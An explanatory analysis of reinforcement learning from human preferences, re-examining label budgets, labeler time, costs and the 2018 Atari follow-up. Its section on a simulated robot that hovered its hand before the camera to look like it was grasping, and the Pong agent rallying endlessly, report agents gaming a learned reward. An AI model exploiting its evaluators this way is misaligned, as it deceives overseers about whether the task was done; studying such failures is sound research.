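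The researchers point out that better organization could fix uneven labeling rates and disagreements between contractors, but they ran no experiment to separate the three causes. They could easily have done so with a program that added random errors to synthetic labels in one run and delivered correct ones in bursts in another.

### Half the labels arrived in the first quarter of training

Contractors answered 500 comparisons of random play before the agent started to learn. The program trained the reward model on these for 200 passes, so that the agent wouldn't pick up bad habits from an untrained reward that it might never unlearn. The other 5,000 labels came in at a falling rate, proportional to 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000) after T time steps. Adding up this rate over the run gives the number of labels collected by step T:

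labels = 500 + 5,000 × ln(1 + T / 5,000,000) / ln 11

The 11 is the value of 1 + T / 5,000,000 when T is 50 million, the end of the run. Half of the 5,000 comparisons have arrived by about step 11.6 million, when the expression reaches the square root of 11, or 3.32. The other half arrives over the remaining 38 million steps.

Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model repeatedly on only the latest 3,000 labels, discarding the oldest as new ones came in. They did this to give new labels enough weight, since the agent's behavior changes as it learns.

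| Time step | Labels collected | Oldest label still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | Random play |
| 5 million | 1,950 | Random play |
| 10 million | 2,790 | Random play |
| 20 million | 3,860 | From step 0.9 million |
| 30 million | 4,560 | From step 3.3 million |
| 40 million | 5,080 | From step 5.7 million |
| 50 million | 5,500 | From step 8 million |

The store of labels reaches its limit of 3,000 at step 11.6 million, so the agent's reward never depends on more than that many at once. The last comparison of random play drops out at about step 16 million. By the end of the run, the store has lost the 2,500 labels from before about step 8 million, out of 5,500 in total. Those labels had already steered the agent while it was learning the basics.

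This may be one reason why 3,300 and 5,500 labels often gave the same score. If the same limit applied to both runs, both reward models were training on the same number of labels by the end. The run with the larger budget had more labels early on and more recent ones later, which would help most in a game where the agent keeps reaching new situations.

The reward model also trained on each label many times. It processed about one label for every ten time steps, or 5 million over a whole run. Since at most 3,000 labels were stored at a time, this is equivalent to more than 1,600 passes through a full store. A network can easily memorize its examples with so much repetition, so the researchers used several safeguards, including dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

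These step counts depend on two readings of the paper, the first of which concerns units. An Atari agent acts once every four frames, so 50 million time steps are 200 million game frames. Christiano and colleagues give the length of a run in time steps but define T in the schedule as frames. If T counted game frames, half of the 5,000 labels would have arrived by about time step 6.8 million, and the final cutoff would come at about 4.3 million. Ibarz and colleagues use the same formula and state that T is the number of steps the agent takes, so the later step counts are more likely to be correct.

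The second concerns the shape of the curve. The formula only approximates it, because the program lowered the rate once every 5 million frames. If the rate started each interval at the formula's value and stayed level until the next cut, the halfway point would move from step 11.6 million to about 9.6 million. With human labelers, all of these timings are approximate anyway.

### Collecting every label at the start

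The researchers tested variants of the method on the Atari games as they had on the robots, with three runs for each variant and 5,500 synthetic labels. In one variant, the program collected all 5,000 of its labels before the agent began to learn. The normal method collected a tenth as many at that stage.

A reward model trained only on early play performed poorly, and on Pong it sometimes led to the endless rallies already mentioned. Christiano and colleagues explain that such a model captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong mostly misses the ball, so clips of its play show many lost points and few won ones. A reward model could learn from them that missing is bad without learning much about scoring, and an agent could then earn high reward by returning the ball forever without winning a point.

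A Pong agent trained with the normal method reached a score of 20 using 3,300 synthetic labels spread over the run, whereas one trained on 5,000 labels collected in advance could end up trading shots forever. A budget of 5,500 comparisons is therefore meaningful only if the schedule for collecting them is also specified, and anyone who labels a large batch first and trains afterwards shouldn't expect the 2017 results.

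Another variant gave the reward model the exact true reward of each clip instead of human comparisons. On the robots this had worked much worse than using comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. For Atari the researchers limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so the model effectively had to predict only whether a reward was positive or negative. The results of the two methods then differed significantly on individual games, but neither method was better overall.

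### Choosing clips by disagreement

Christiano and colleagues showed labelers the pairs on which the three reward models disagreed most, a rule intended to reduce the number of labels the agent needed. They tested the rule against a variant that kept the three models but picked pairs at random, and the rule did worse than random selection on some tasks.

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues went back to choosing clips at random. An independent reproduction on Pong and Enduro also used random clips, because early experiments suggested that training succeeded more often with them.

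One plausible reason for the failure is that the models disagree most about strange moments that hardly ever occur, so labels used on those moments are missing from the ordinary play that makes up most of the game. Another is that three networks trained on a few hundred labels may disagree because of how each was initialized, in which case the rule selects pairs more or less at random and uses extra computation to do so. None of the three teams reports an experiment that would decide between these explanations.

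The 2017 test was poorly suited to detecting a saving in labels. It used 5,500 synthetic labels, and 3,300 had done equally well on four of the six games with known scores. When labels are already plentiful, a rule that makes each one more informative has little room to improve the final score. A fairer test would have compared the two ways of choosing pairs at a few hundred labels. It would also have used human labelers, because pairs on which the three reward models disagree may also be hard for a person to judge, and a "can't tell" answer takes time without adding a label.

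Nobody has shown that the 2017 experiments would have needed more than 5,500 comparisons per game if the program had picked them at random. Someone repeating the experiment could therefore train one reward model instead of three without expecting the change in how clips are chosen to require more labels.

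## The backflip and other behaviors with no built-in reward

Besides the standard robot and Atari tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to perform three behaviors that had no built-in reward. They kept the settings from the earlier experiments.

| Behavior | Comparisons | Labeling time | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper does backflips | 900 | Under an hour | It consistently flips, lands upright and repeats. |
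| Half-Cheetah moves forward on one leg | 800 | Under an hour | A video, with no further description |
| An Enduro car keeps level with other cars | About 1,300 | Not given separately | It stays almost exactly even with moving cars for much of the episode. |

The researchers labeled all three behaviors themselves. They knew what they wanted to see and understood how the agent learned from their answers, so the number of comparisons they used doesn't show how many a contractor would have needed. The announcement by Leike and colleagues obscures this difference by saying that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert is sometimes enough and giving the backflip as an example. Answering 900 comparisons in 30 minutes means spending two seconds on each, while contractors averaged three to five seconds. The paper's figure of "less than an hour" is more plausible, since it works out at under four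 seconds per answer.

Non-experts may well be able to teach a flip. *Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, an undated tutorial from the crowdsourcing company Toloka, explains how to have paid crowd workers label Hopper's flips and shows a video of the result. Its code requests 9,000 comparisons, ten times the 2017 number, and it recommends having three to five people label each one. Toloka sells this kind of labeling and doesn't report trying fewer comparisons, so the tutorial doesn't show that non-experts need that many.

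The Enduro agent used 1,300 comparisons, far fewer than the 5,500 of a standard Atari run, probably because it trained for only 4 million frames, compared with 50 million time steps in a standard run. The standard schedule would have collected about 1,700 labels by that point, or about 900 if the 4 million are game frames rather than agent steps, so the Enduro agent's labeling rate was ordinary.

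Christiano and colleagues write that this agent "gets confused by changes in background". The scenery in Enduro changes during a race, such as from day to night. Both the policy and the reward model work from raw pixels, so a dark road is a very different input from a sunlit one, and few of the 1,300 comparisons may have shown a dark road. The paper doesn't say which network caused the confusion. More comparisons from later in the race might have helped the reward model, or the policy might have needed longer training. Matthew Rahtz later independently trained an Enduro agent that also kept level with other cars.

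### Judging success without a score

For behaviors with no built-in reward, the researchers stated a goal in words, had a person judge how well the agent met it, and published videos.

A video is good evidence that the agent learned the behavior, since most people can recognize a backflip and a robot won't land a series of them by chance. It is much weaker evidence of reliability, because the researchers don't report how many flips Hopper attempted and landed, how many training runs they tried, or whether any failed. Runs vary so much that a reader can't tell whether 900 comparisons, which were enough at least once, would teach a backflip every time. The researchers also report no run with fewer comparisons, so 900 may not be the minimum.

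The 2017 experiment could easily have included a count of flips. Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) counted them when they compared the 2017 method with their own in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*. With the 2017 method, they trained Hopper on 350 comparisons, well under half the number used in 2017, and its highest-scoring eight-second episode contained one flip. Of those comparisons, 200 were of random behavior, which rarely contains anything like a flip. Under the 2017 settings, only a quarter would be. The result suggests that 350 comparisons, divided this way, are too few for repeated backflips, but it doesn't contradict the claim about 900.

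### Double backflips

Other researchers have since taught Hopper a harder trick, flipping twice in each jump, from 300 comparisons that they answered themselves (*Preference Transformer*, 2023). Their reward model takes the robot's recent history into account, whereas the 2017 model scores each moment separately. When they tried a model that scores moments separately, the robot failed to learn the double flip. They argue that the reward has to capture the number of rotations, which a single moment doesn't show.

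A later result makes that explanation less certain. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a Hopper to do a double backflip with 1,032 labels, using three small networks the same size as the 2017 reward models. They don't describe adding memory to these networks. A robot that jumps high and spins fast enough will turn twice before it lands, even if its reward doesn't count turns. The failed run may therefore have needed more labels or different training settings rather than a reward model with memory.

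The 1,032 labels came from far fewer answers, because the labeler compared two groups of clips at a time and the program turned each answer into as many labels as there were clips in the larger group. Preferring a group of eight clips to a group of five, for example, produced eight labels. Time is a fairer basis for comparison with 2017. Kompatscher and colleagues spent 34 minutes on the double flip, while the 2017 researchers spent just under an hour on the single one. Neither team reports how often its robot landed.

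### What "900 bits of feedback" means

OpenAI announced that its algorithm needed "900 bits of feedback" to learn the backflip, while Leike and colleagues wrote of "around 900 pieces of feedback". The second wording is safer because an answer doesn't always provide one bit of information.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer that someone could have predicted carries less. If one clip has a probability p of winning a two-way choice, the answer carries on average

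H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.84 bits when p is 0.73, and only 0.47 bits when p is 0.9. If every one of the 900 comparisons had a 90% favorite, the answers would have carried about 420 bits in total.

Choosing clips by disagreement probably made the answers less predictable than that, because when the three reward models disagree strongly, their average prediction can't be close to 0 or 1. But under the standard robot settings, the first 225 comparisons used clips of random behavior, before the reward models had learned enough for their disagreements to be very informative.

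Mistakes reduce the information further. At the 5% error rate built into the reward model, even an evenly balanced question yields only 1 − H(0.05) = 0.71 bits about the person's true preference, or about 640 bits over 900 answers.

Allowing ties could raise the total above 900 bits, because an answer with three possible labels (left, right and tie) can carry up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Nobody has published the backflip labels or the share of ties, so the actual amount of information is unknown.

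The figure also leaves out about 70 hours of simulated experience, which made up most of what the agent learned from. The labels indicated which behavior was better, but the policy learned how to produce it from that experience.

### A backflip reward written by hand

In the introduction to their paper, Christiano and colleagues write that it is unclear how to write a reward by hand for these new behaviors. For the backflip, OpenAI managed it in two hours and published the code, which amounts to this formula:

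reward = backward rotation speed × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

Joint power is the sum of the torque at each of the three joints times the speed at which that joint turns. Suppose the robot rotates backward at 5 radians per second, with its joints still and no backward movement. It earns 5 × 1.36 = 6.8 per step if its torso is 1.2 meters up, and 5 × 1.15 = 5.75 if its torso is 0.5 meters up. Most of the reward comes from rotating, and no term rewards an upright landing. A person comparing clips can consider the landing and anything else that makes a flip look good.

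The robot trained on this formula did flip, but OpenAI judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip trained from comparisons and showed the two side by side. For this one behavior, the researchers got a better-looking flip from an hour of answering questions than from two hours of writing a reward, though they already had a working labeling system.

This comparison doesn't show that labeling is generally faster or better. It involves one behavior and one formula, and the people who judged elegance had built the method that won. Another hour of work on the formula, perhaps to add a bonus for landing upright, might have made its backflip as elegant. The labeling time also excludes the work of building the system, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the two hours spent on the formula include test runs.

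A hand-written reward can also be reused without collecting more human feedback. Gandhi and colleagues trained a Hopper robot on a backflip reward that they credit to the 2017 work, and it flipped twice in eight seconds, while their robot trained on 350 comparisons flipped once. Their results also show that such a reward is a poor measure of flipping. Their own method, in which people rate how closely the robot matches a video, also produced two flips but scored only 3,365 on the hand-written reward, compared with 19,860 for the robot trained directly on it.

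The 2017 researchers could have run a more informative test by training a robot on 900 synthetic labels computed from their formula. This would have shown how much of the elegance came from human judgment and how much from learning a reward from comparisons, but they don't report such a run.

Writing a reward no longer takes two hours of a person's time. *Text2Reward* (2023) includes reward code that a language model wrote for a Hopper backflip from a description of the task. But someone still has to check what the code rewards. Its main term is the rotation speed of the foot joint in either direction, so that term can't distinguish a backflip from a front flip, as a person watching the robot could do at once.

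### The robot that only appeared to grasp

Labelers could see nearly everything that mattered about a backflip, because Hopper moves in a flat plane and a video from the side shows the whole movement. In another experiment, which OpenAI describes, the video did not show whether a simulated robot had grasped an object as it was supposed to. The robot instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it appeared to be holding the object.

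DeepMind (2020) later cited this case as an example of inaccurate human feedback misleading a reward model. The labelers preferred clips that looked like grasping, so the policy could earn the reward without grasping anything.

More comparisons from the same camera would only have strengthened the reward for hovering in front of the object, because the camera angle led labelers to make the same mistake repeatedly. Random mistakes, by contrast, tend to cancel out over many labels.

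OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped labelers estimate depth. The experiment doesn't appear in the paper, and the announcement gives no number of comparisons for either the first attempt or the corrected version.

Judging success from video has the same weakness. Anyone evaluating the robot from the labelers' camera angle would have counted the false grasp as a success, whereas a true reward based on the object's position could have exposed it. When a behavior has no true reward, researchers need a check that doesn't depend on the labelers' view, such as a second camera or simulator data on whether the hand is touching the object.

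## Labeler hours, cost and the share of experience that was judged

Christiano and colleagues report that contractors took an average of 3 to 5 seconds to answer each comparison. The last column of this table applies that rate to every run in the 2017 paper that used human labels.

| Task | Comparisons | Labeler | Stated time | Time at 3 to 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Ant, Pendulum, Double pendulum | 700 each | Contractors | From 30 minutes | 35 to 58 minutes |
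| Cheetah, Reacher | 700 each | An author | From 30 minutes | 35 to 58 minutes |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Up to 5 hours | 4.6 to 7.6 hours |
| Hopper backflip | 900 | Authors | Under an hour | 45 to 75 minutes |
| Half-Cheetah on one leg | 800 | Authors | Under an hour | 40 to 67 minutes |
| Enduro, level with other cars | About 1,300 | Authors | Not given separately | 65 to 108 minutes |

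These 18 runs used 47,100 comparisons in total, or 39 to 65 hours of labeling, which one person could have done in less than two working weeks.

### Checking the stated times

To give the 5,500 labels for an Atari game in five hours, contractors had to spend 3.3 seconds on each, near the fast end of their range. At 4 seconds per label, a game would take 6.1 hours. The five-hour figure probably comes from rounding the number of labels, since Christiano and colleagues equate 5,000 labels with roughly five hours of work in a footnote on costs. That is 3.6 seconds per label, a pace at which 5,500 labels would take five and a half hours.

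In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues assumed a slower rate of 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each, to plot their results against human effort. At that rate, the labeling for one Atari game in the 2017 experiments would have taken 7.3 hours. They don't explain where the rate comes from, but some of them had worked on the 2017 experiments, so it may reflect experience with the same kind of labeling.

In their results section, Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and the lower figure is harder to explain. Answering 700 comparisons in 30 minutes means 2.6 seconds each, a little faster than the range they give for a single answer, so the 30 minutes may be 35 rounded down. In their introduction they put the lower figure at 15 minutes, which would leave 1.3 seconds per answer, less than the 1.5 seconds that the clips last.

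No complete human run fits into fifteen minutes, because at 3 to 5 seconds each, a person can answer only 180 to 300 comparisons in that time, and the smallest human budget was 700. The fifteen-minute figure might come from the smallest synthetic budget, since 350 labels are half of 700 and fifteen minutes is half of thirty. Or it might describe an easy task, such as Pendulum, that an agent learned before the contractor had finished. According to the introduction, this much feedback "suffices" for learning, which is consistent with the second explanation, but the paper doesn't identify the task. At 3 seconds each, 700 comparisons take thirty-five minutes, which is a safer minimum for anyone repeating a robot experiment.

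The abstract gives "about an hour of human time" for the new behaviors. At an ordinary pace of 4 seconds per answer, labeling for the backflip and the one-legged run would each take about that long. Labeling for the Enduro behavior in an hour would require an answer every 2.8 seconds, so it probably took longer.

### Newer studies measured slower answers

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) timed two people on similar comparisons in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, using 20-step clips of a car-racing game. The first labeler averaged 7.1 seconds per comparison when choosing a winner and 7.4 seconds when a tie was also allowed. The second averaged 6.4 and 7.5 seconds. Individual times varied widely, with standard deviations of 5 to 7 seconds.

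In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a version of the Cheetah robot, which the 2017 researchers had also labeled themselves. Two of the paper's authors did the labeling, and each compared 200 pairs of 50-step clips in under 30 minutes, or less than 9 seconds per answer. That figure is an upper limit on the time per answer, so it doesn't contradict the 2017 rate.

| Source of the rate | Seconds per answer | Time for 700 | Time for 5,500 |
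|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 3 to 5 | 35 to 58 minutes | 4.6 to 7.6 hours |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 4.8 | 56 minutes | 7.3 hours |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | 6.4 to 7.5 | 75 to 87 minutes | 9.8 to 11.4 hours |
| Adikari and colleagues | Under 9 | Under 105 minutes | Under 13.8 hours |

The labeling tool of Kompatscher and colleagues, in which a person compares groups of clips, provides indirect evidence for a slower rate. Experts produced 86.7% more labels with it than by comparing single pairs. The researchers took about 35 minutes to produce 601 labels that taught Half-Cheetah to stand up, and 40 minutes to produce 616 that taught Walker to do the splits. That is 3.5 and 3.9 seconds per label, no faster than the 2017 contractors, who compared one pair at a time. If the 86.7% advantage held in these sessions, single pairs would have taken 6.5 to 7.3 seconds per label.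 The same calculation for the researchers' double backflip gives 3.7 seconds, which is within the 2017 range.

The 2017 contractors may have been faster than the labelers in newer studies. They answered hundreds or thousands of comparisons, used the arrow keys, and had instructions to judge only what they saw. The car-racing clips came from a learned simulator that sometimes produced faulty images, which probably slowed people down. None of the newer studies timed contractors over thousands of comparisons, so they can't show that the 2017 rate is wrong. But they suggest that a team with new labelers should allow about 7 seconds per answer, or 82 minutes for a robot task and nearly 11 hours for an Atari game.

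The time per answer also depends heavily on what people look at. Christiano and colleagues note that earlier experiments by Riad Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole trajectories instead of short clips. The 2017 experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time, so each of the earlier comparisons must have taken more than ten times as long. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), people choosing the signals that a robot should use took 27 seconds per query. The number of comparisons is therefore a poor measure of human effort unless the length and type of clip are also known.

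### Work that the totals leave out

The stated hours cover answering comparisons. Contractors and researchers also spent time on other work, only some of which a reader can estimate.

Before labeling, each Atari contractor had to read the instructions and play the game for five minutes. The playing time added less than 2% to five hours of work if one contractor labeled a whole game, and totaled 25 minutes if five contractors shared it. Christiano and colleagues thank four contractors by name and mention others, but don't report how many worked on each run.

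A newer study shows how much preparation can add to labeling time when each person labels few clips. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants read instructions modeled partly on the 2017 ones, practiced, rated 159 clips of Reacher and 115 of Hopper, and filled in surveys. The whole session took about an hour, or 13 seconds per rating, although participants rated clips one at a time instead of comparing them.

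The paper doesn't report how often contractors answered "can't tell", a response that was discarded. If they did so 10% of the time and the budget includes only usable labels, they looked at about 6,100 pairs to produce 5,500 labels. The extra 600 would take 30 to 50 minutes at the usual rate, perhaps longer, since people may hesitate before giving up on a pair. If the budget includes every question, the discarded answers add no time but leave the agent with fewer labels.

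Both labelers in the study by Kazantzidis and colleagues skipped the same 172 of 600 pairs (29%), partly because of the faulty images. The share of pairs discarded in the 2017 experiments was probably lower, except perhaps on Pendulum, because clips from MuJoCo and Atari don't have faulty images.

An Atari run took about a day, with much more labeling scheduled at the start than at the end. After the 500 comparisons of random play, the schedule required about 725 labels in the first hour of training, or 36 to 60 minutes of work for one person. In the last hour it required about 80, or 4 to 7 minutes of work. Someone following the schedule exactly would have had to be available day and night, with nothing to do most of the time.

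The researchers had contractors book time slots, which they could start up to 30 minutes early or late for the Atari tasks. When clips ran out, contractors were to wait a minute and reload the page, and to message the team if the problem lasted more than a couple of minutes. The schedule allows an estimate of the planned hourly workload, but not of how long contractors actually waited or how much time the researchers spent supervising them. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues had people label clips in batches about every six hours, so labelers did not have to be constantly present.

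Nobody outside the team can estimate how long people spent labeling trial runs, because Christiano and colleagues report no hours for their early tests of clip lengths and of scoring clips instead of comparing them. They also don't report whether they repeated any human run before publishing one. The contractors' guide includes instructions for keeping level with other cars in Enduro, although the authors labeled the published run themselves, so contractors may have labeled an earlier attempt that the budget of 1,300 leaves out.

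### Were more label savings worth pursuing?

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labor for one Atari run cost about $36, based on five hours at the US minimum wage of $7.25. Computing cost about $25 for a day of training, using a virtual machine with 16 processors and one graphics card that rented for about $700 a month.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns, because computing cost about as much as the labels. Paying someone the minimum wage to watch all 926 hours of play would have cost about $6,700. The method cut that to $36, so a method that needed no labels could save only $36 more per run.

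Still, labor made up 59% of the $61 total, so halving the number of labels would have reduced the cost of a run by 30%. The labor estimate is also low. It rises to $53 at the rate Ibarz and colleagues used and to about $78 at 7 seconds per answer. Keeping one person on call for the whole day would cost $174. The footnote uses the minimum wage as an illustration, and the paper doesn't report what the contractors earned.

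The conclusion is weakest for tasks that only an expert can judge. Kompatscher and colleagues say that medical doctors' time, for example, is too valuable for thousands of pairwise comparisons. At $100 an hour, five hours of labeling would cost $500, twenty times as much as the computing. A method that halved the number of labels would then nearly halve the total cost. Cheaper computing would also make labels a larger share of the cost. Christiano and colleagues were right that labels had become affordable for simple games judged by low-paid workers, but their figures don't show that saving labels was no longer worthwhile in general.

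By the same figures, two more human runs for each of the seven games would have matched the three runs behind each synthetic result and cost about $850 in labor and computing. Labor for one run of a robot task comes to only $4 to $7 at the minimum wage. Cost therefore doesn't explain why each human result comes from a single run, though the work of organizing contractors might.

### How much of the agent's experience did people judge?

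In the paper's abstract, Christiano and colleagues write that people gave feedback on "less than 1%" of the agent's interactions with its environment. For a standard Atari run this is correct:

5,500 comparisons × 2 clips × 25 steps = 275,000 steps

275,000 / 50,000,000 = 0.55%

The exact share may be slightly lower, because two clips can overlap and show some of the same steps. Ibarz and colleagues allow for this when they write that their 6,800 labels covered "at most" 340,000 steps, or 0.68% of a run.

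The claim that people judged less than 1% of the agent's experience doesn't clearly hold for the new behaviors. The backflip's 900 comparisons covered 45 minutes of clips, about 1.1% of the roughly 70 hours of simulated experience OpenAI reported. For the Enduro agent that kept level with other cars, 1,300 comparisons covered 65,000 agent steps. That is 1.6% of its 4 million frames if a frame means one agent step and 6.5% if it means one game frame. The share is higher in shorter runs because many of the labels are scheduled early. For the robots, 700 comparisons covered 21,000 to 84,000 steps, so the share falls below 1% only in runs longer than 2.1 to 8.4 million steps, depending on the robot.

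Christiano and colleagues give a different share in the abstract on the conference's website, "about 0.1%", which is less than a fifth of the Atari result. At 0.1%, people would have judged 50,000 steps of an Atari run, which takes only 1,000 comparisons. The lower figure agrees with the paper's discussion, where the researchers say that learning a reward model reduces the need for human interaction by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", or a thousandfold.

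Neither statement comes with a calculation. The 0.1% figure may come from mixing up units, since dividing 275,000 agent steps by the run's 200 million game frames gives 0.14%, but this is a guess. Counting each comparison as a single piece of feedback gives only 0.011%, or 5,500 out of 50 million. The published settings for the standard Atari runs give 0.55%.

The reduction in human time is also smaller than a thousandfold. Answering 5,500 comparisons took about 120 to 200 times less time than watching all 926 hours of play would have. Playing every pair once, side by side, takes two and a half hours. Contractors spent the rest of their time replaying clips, deciding and waiting for the next pair.

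## The 2018 Atari follow-up by the same laboratories

In 2018, six researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI returned to Atari to fix two weaknesses of learning from comparisons alone. An agent that explores poorly produces clips that look much alike, so a labeler can't teach it much. Comparisons also convey information slowly, at a rate Ibarz and colleagues estimated to be a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. To address these weaknesses, they started the agent off with demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert playing the game. They also trained agents without demonstrations, and those runs partly repeat the 2017 Atari experiments.

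### What changed from 2017

Ibarz and colleagues kept the clip length, the possible answers, the formula that turns answers into rewards, and the basic design of the reward model. They changed much of the rest:

| | 2017 | 2018, without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | A2C, a synchronous form of A3C | DQN with later improvements |
| Reward models | Three, averaged | One |
| Clips shown | Pairs the models disagree on | Random pairs |
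| Labels in use | The latest 3,000 | All collected so far |
| Labels processed by the reward model | About 1 per 10 agent steps | 1 per agent step |
| Largest synthetic budget with published scores | 5,500 | 6,800 |

DQN estimates how much reward each joystick action will lead to and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It stores up to a million past steps and trains on them repeatedly, whereas A2C learns from new experience and then discards it. The steps are stored without rewards. The current reward model computes a step's reward each time DQN trains on it, so a correction to the reward model also applies to old experience. Christiano and colleagues had chosen A2C partly because it works well with a changing reward, but the 2018 results show that DQN can also learn under those conditions.

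The runs without demonstrations are only a partial replication because so many things changed at once. They test whether the approach still works with a different learning algorithm, but they can't show what caused any difference in scores. They also used only synthetic labels, so the team did not repeat the 2017 runs in which people taught an agent from scratch.

The experiments covered nine games: six of the seven from 2017, plus Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which the researchers chose because they are hard to explore. They tried budgets of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, and ran each synthetic condition three times. They assumed a rate of 750 labels an hour, so these budgets correspond to 9.1, 4.5, 2.3 and 1.5 hours of human work.

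Contractors with no reinforcement learning experience supplied labels at the two larger budgets, always for agents that had demonstrations. The team had only one human-labeled run per game for its comparison of learned rewards with game scores. If contractors labeled one run of each game at each of these two budgets, they gave 91,800 answers, which would take about 122 hours.

In these runs, people labeled clips about every six hours, and the agent completed about 1.2 million of its 50 million steps between sessions. At that pace a run takes more than ten days, compared with about one day in 2017.

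### Scores without demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues published this comparison for the six games that both papers cover. All the scores come from synthetic labels.

| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels | A3C, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
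| Q*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

Only Pong and Seaquest had similar results in both years. The researchers attribute the differences to the change from A3C to DQN, and good independent evidence supports this for Enduro. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the paper that introduced A3C, lists scores for agents trained on the true reward. On Enduro, A3C scored about −82, the original DQN 476, and improved versions of DQN between 1,217 and 2,077. The tests began partway through games that people had played, and an agent loses points when other cars overtake it. A3C therefore fails at Enduro even when trained on the game score itself, so more labels of the same kind were unlikely to help.

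BeamRider is harder to explain. In the same 2016 comparison, A3C scored between 13,236 and 24,622, depending on the version, and the original DQN scored 8,672. But two of the improvements used in the 2018 agent had raised DQN's score to 14,591 and 26,173 when tested separately, so the choice of algorithm alone doesn't explain a score of 3,000. However, an agent of the 2018 type that had demonstrations and learned from the true reward scored 5,170, so that type of agent seems to play BeamRider poorly whatever reward it receives. Most of the fall from 10,000 to 3,000 probably has little to do with the labels.

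The Breakout score rose from 20 to 100, but scores in this game are noisy. The best strategy is to break a hole in one side of the wall and send the ball through it, so that it bounces behind the wall and destroys many blocks. An agent that discovers this scores far higher. With three runs per condition, one lucky run can raise the average a lot, so the gap between 40 and 100 is weak evidence that doubling the labels helped.

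### Is a budget a property of the game?

On BeamRider and Q\*bert, the agents with 6,800 labels scored lower than those with 3,400. Ibarz and colleagues remark that BeamRider without demonstrations peaks at a low number of labels and then gets worse, but they don't explain why. Chance is a plausible explanation, since each score is an average of three runs. Q\*bert had seemed to need many labels in the 2017 experiments, but in 2018 its score was lower with more labels. Either that need depends on the learning algorithm or one of the two differences is noise.

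In the 2018 experiments, DQN solved Pong with 1,133 labels and scored 1,400 on Enduro with 3,400, but without demonstrations it made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye even with 6,800. Despite these results, researchers still cite the 2017 budget as though Atari games required it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), for example, describes the method as needing over 5,500 labels per policy to train Atari games.

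The number of labels a game needs depends on the whole training setup, including the learning algorithm, the label schedule and especially what the agent can already do when labeling starts. With demonstrations, extra labels improved the scores on BeamRider, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. On Enduro, they helped only without demonstrations.

Demonstrations were the only addition that clearly reduced the number of labels needed. The researchers also tried to make the reward model learn more from each label, with little success. Reusing the early layers of a network trained on photographs helped slightly on a few games. A standard technique for learning from unlabeled images, applied to screens nobody had judged, barely reduced the number of labels needed and made training less stable. Sharing learned screen features between the policy and the reward model also destabilized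 training.

### How much labeling the demonstrations saved

The recordings came from an expert game tester and had already been used to train agents in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), which introduced the version of DQN that Ibarz and colleagues used. Each game had three to nine recorded episodes. At 15 steps per second, the total per game ranges from 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert.

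The agent first learns to imitate the expert. The program then collects its initial clips from this imitating agent, so the first 500 comparisons show somewhat competent play instead of random joystick movements. After the reward model trains on the answers, the agent goes through the demonstrations again, now with predicted rewards attached, before starting the usual loop of playing and learning.

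According to the researchers, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The reduction was larger on Q\*bert, where an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 labels beat an agent with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Counting both playing and labeling, the first agent required about 2.9 hours of human time and the second about 9.1. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half of them worked about as well as the full set.

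Demonstrations helped most in Q\*bert, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. On Hero, an agent without them didn't improve when it received more labels. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Points are so rare in those two games that many of the synthetic labels are ties, the problem that had held back the Enduro agent in 2017. The expert's recordings show the agent where the points are.

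Recordings of the expert can also supply labels without a person comparing clips. In some runs, the program paired each of the 1,000 clips in the first 500 comparisons with a random clip of the expert and labeled the expert's clip as the better one. This added 1,000 labels to the 6,800 and improved the scores on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. On Private Eye, ordinary comparisons made the agent worse than simple imitation unless the program added these automatic labels. On Breakout, the automatic labels hurt performance because the expert never sent the ball behind the wall.

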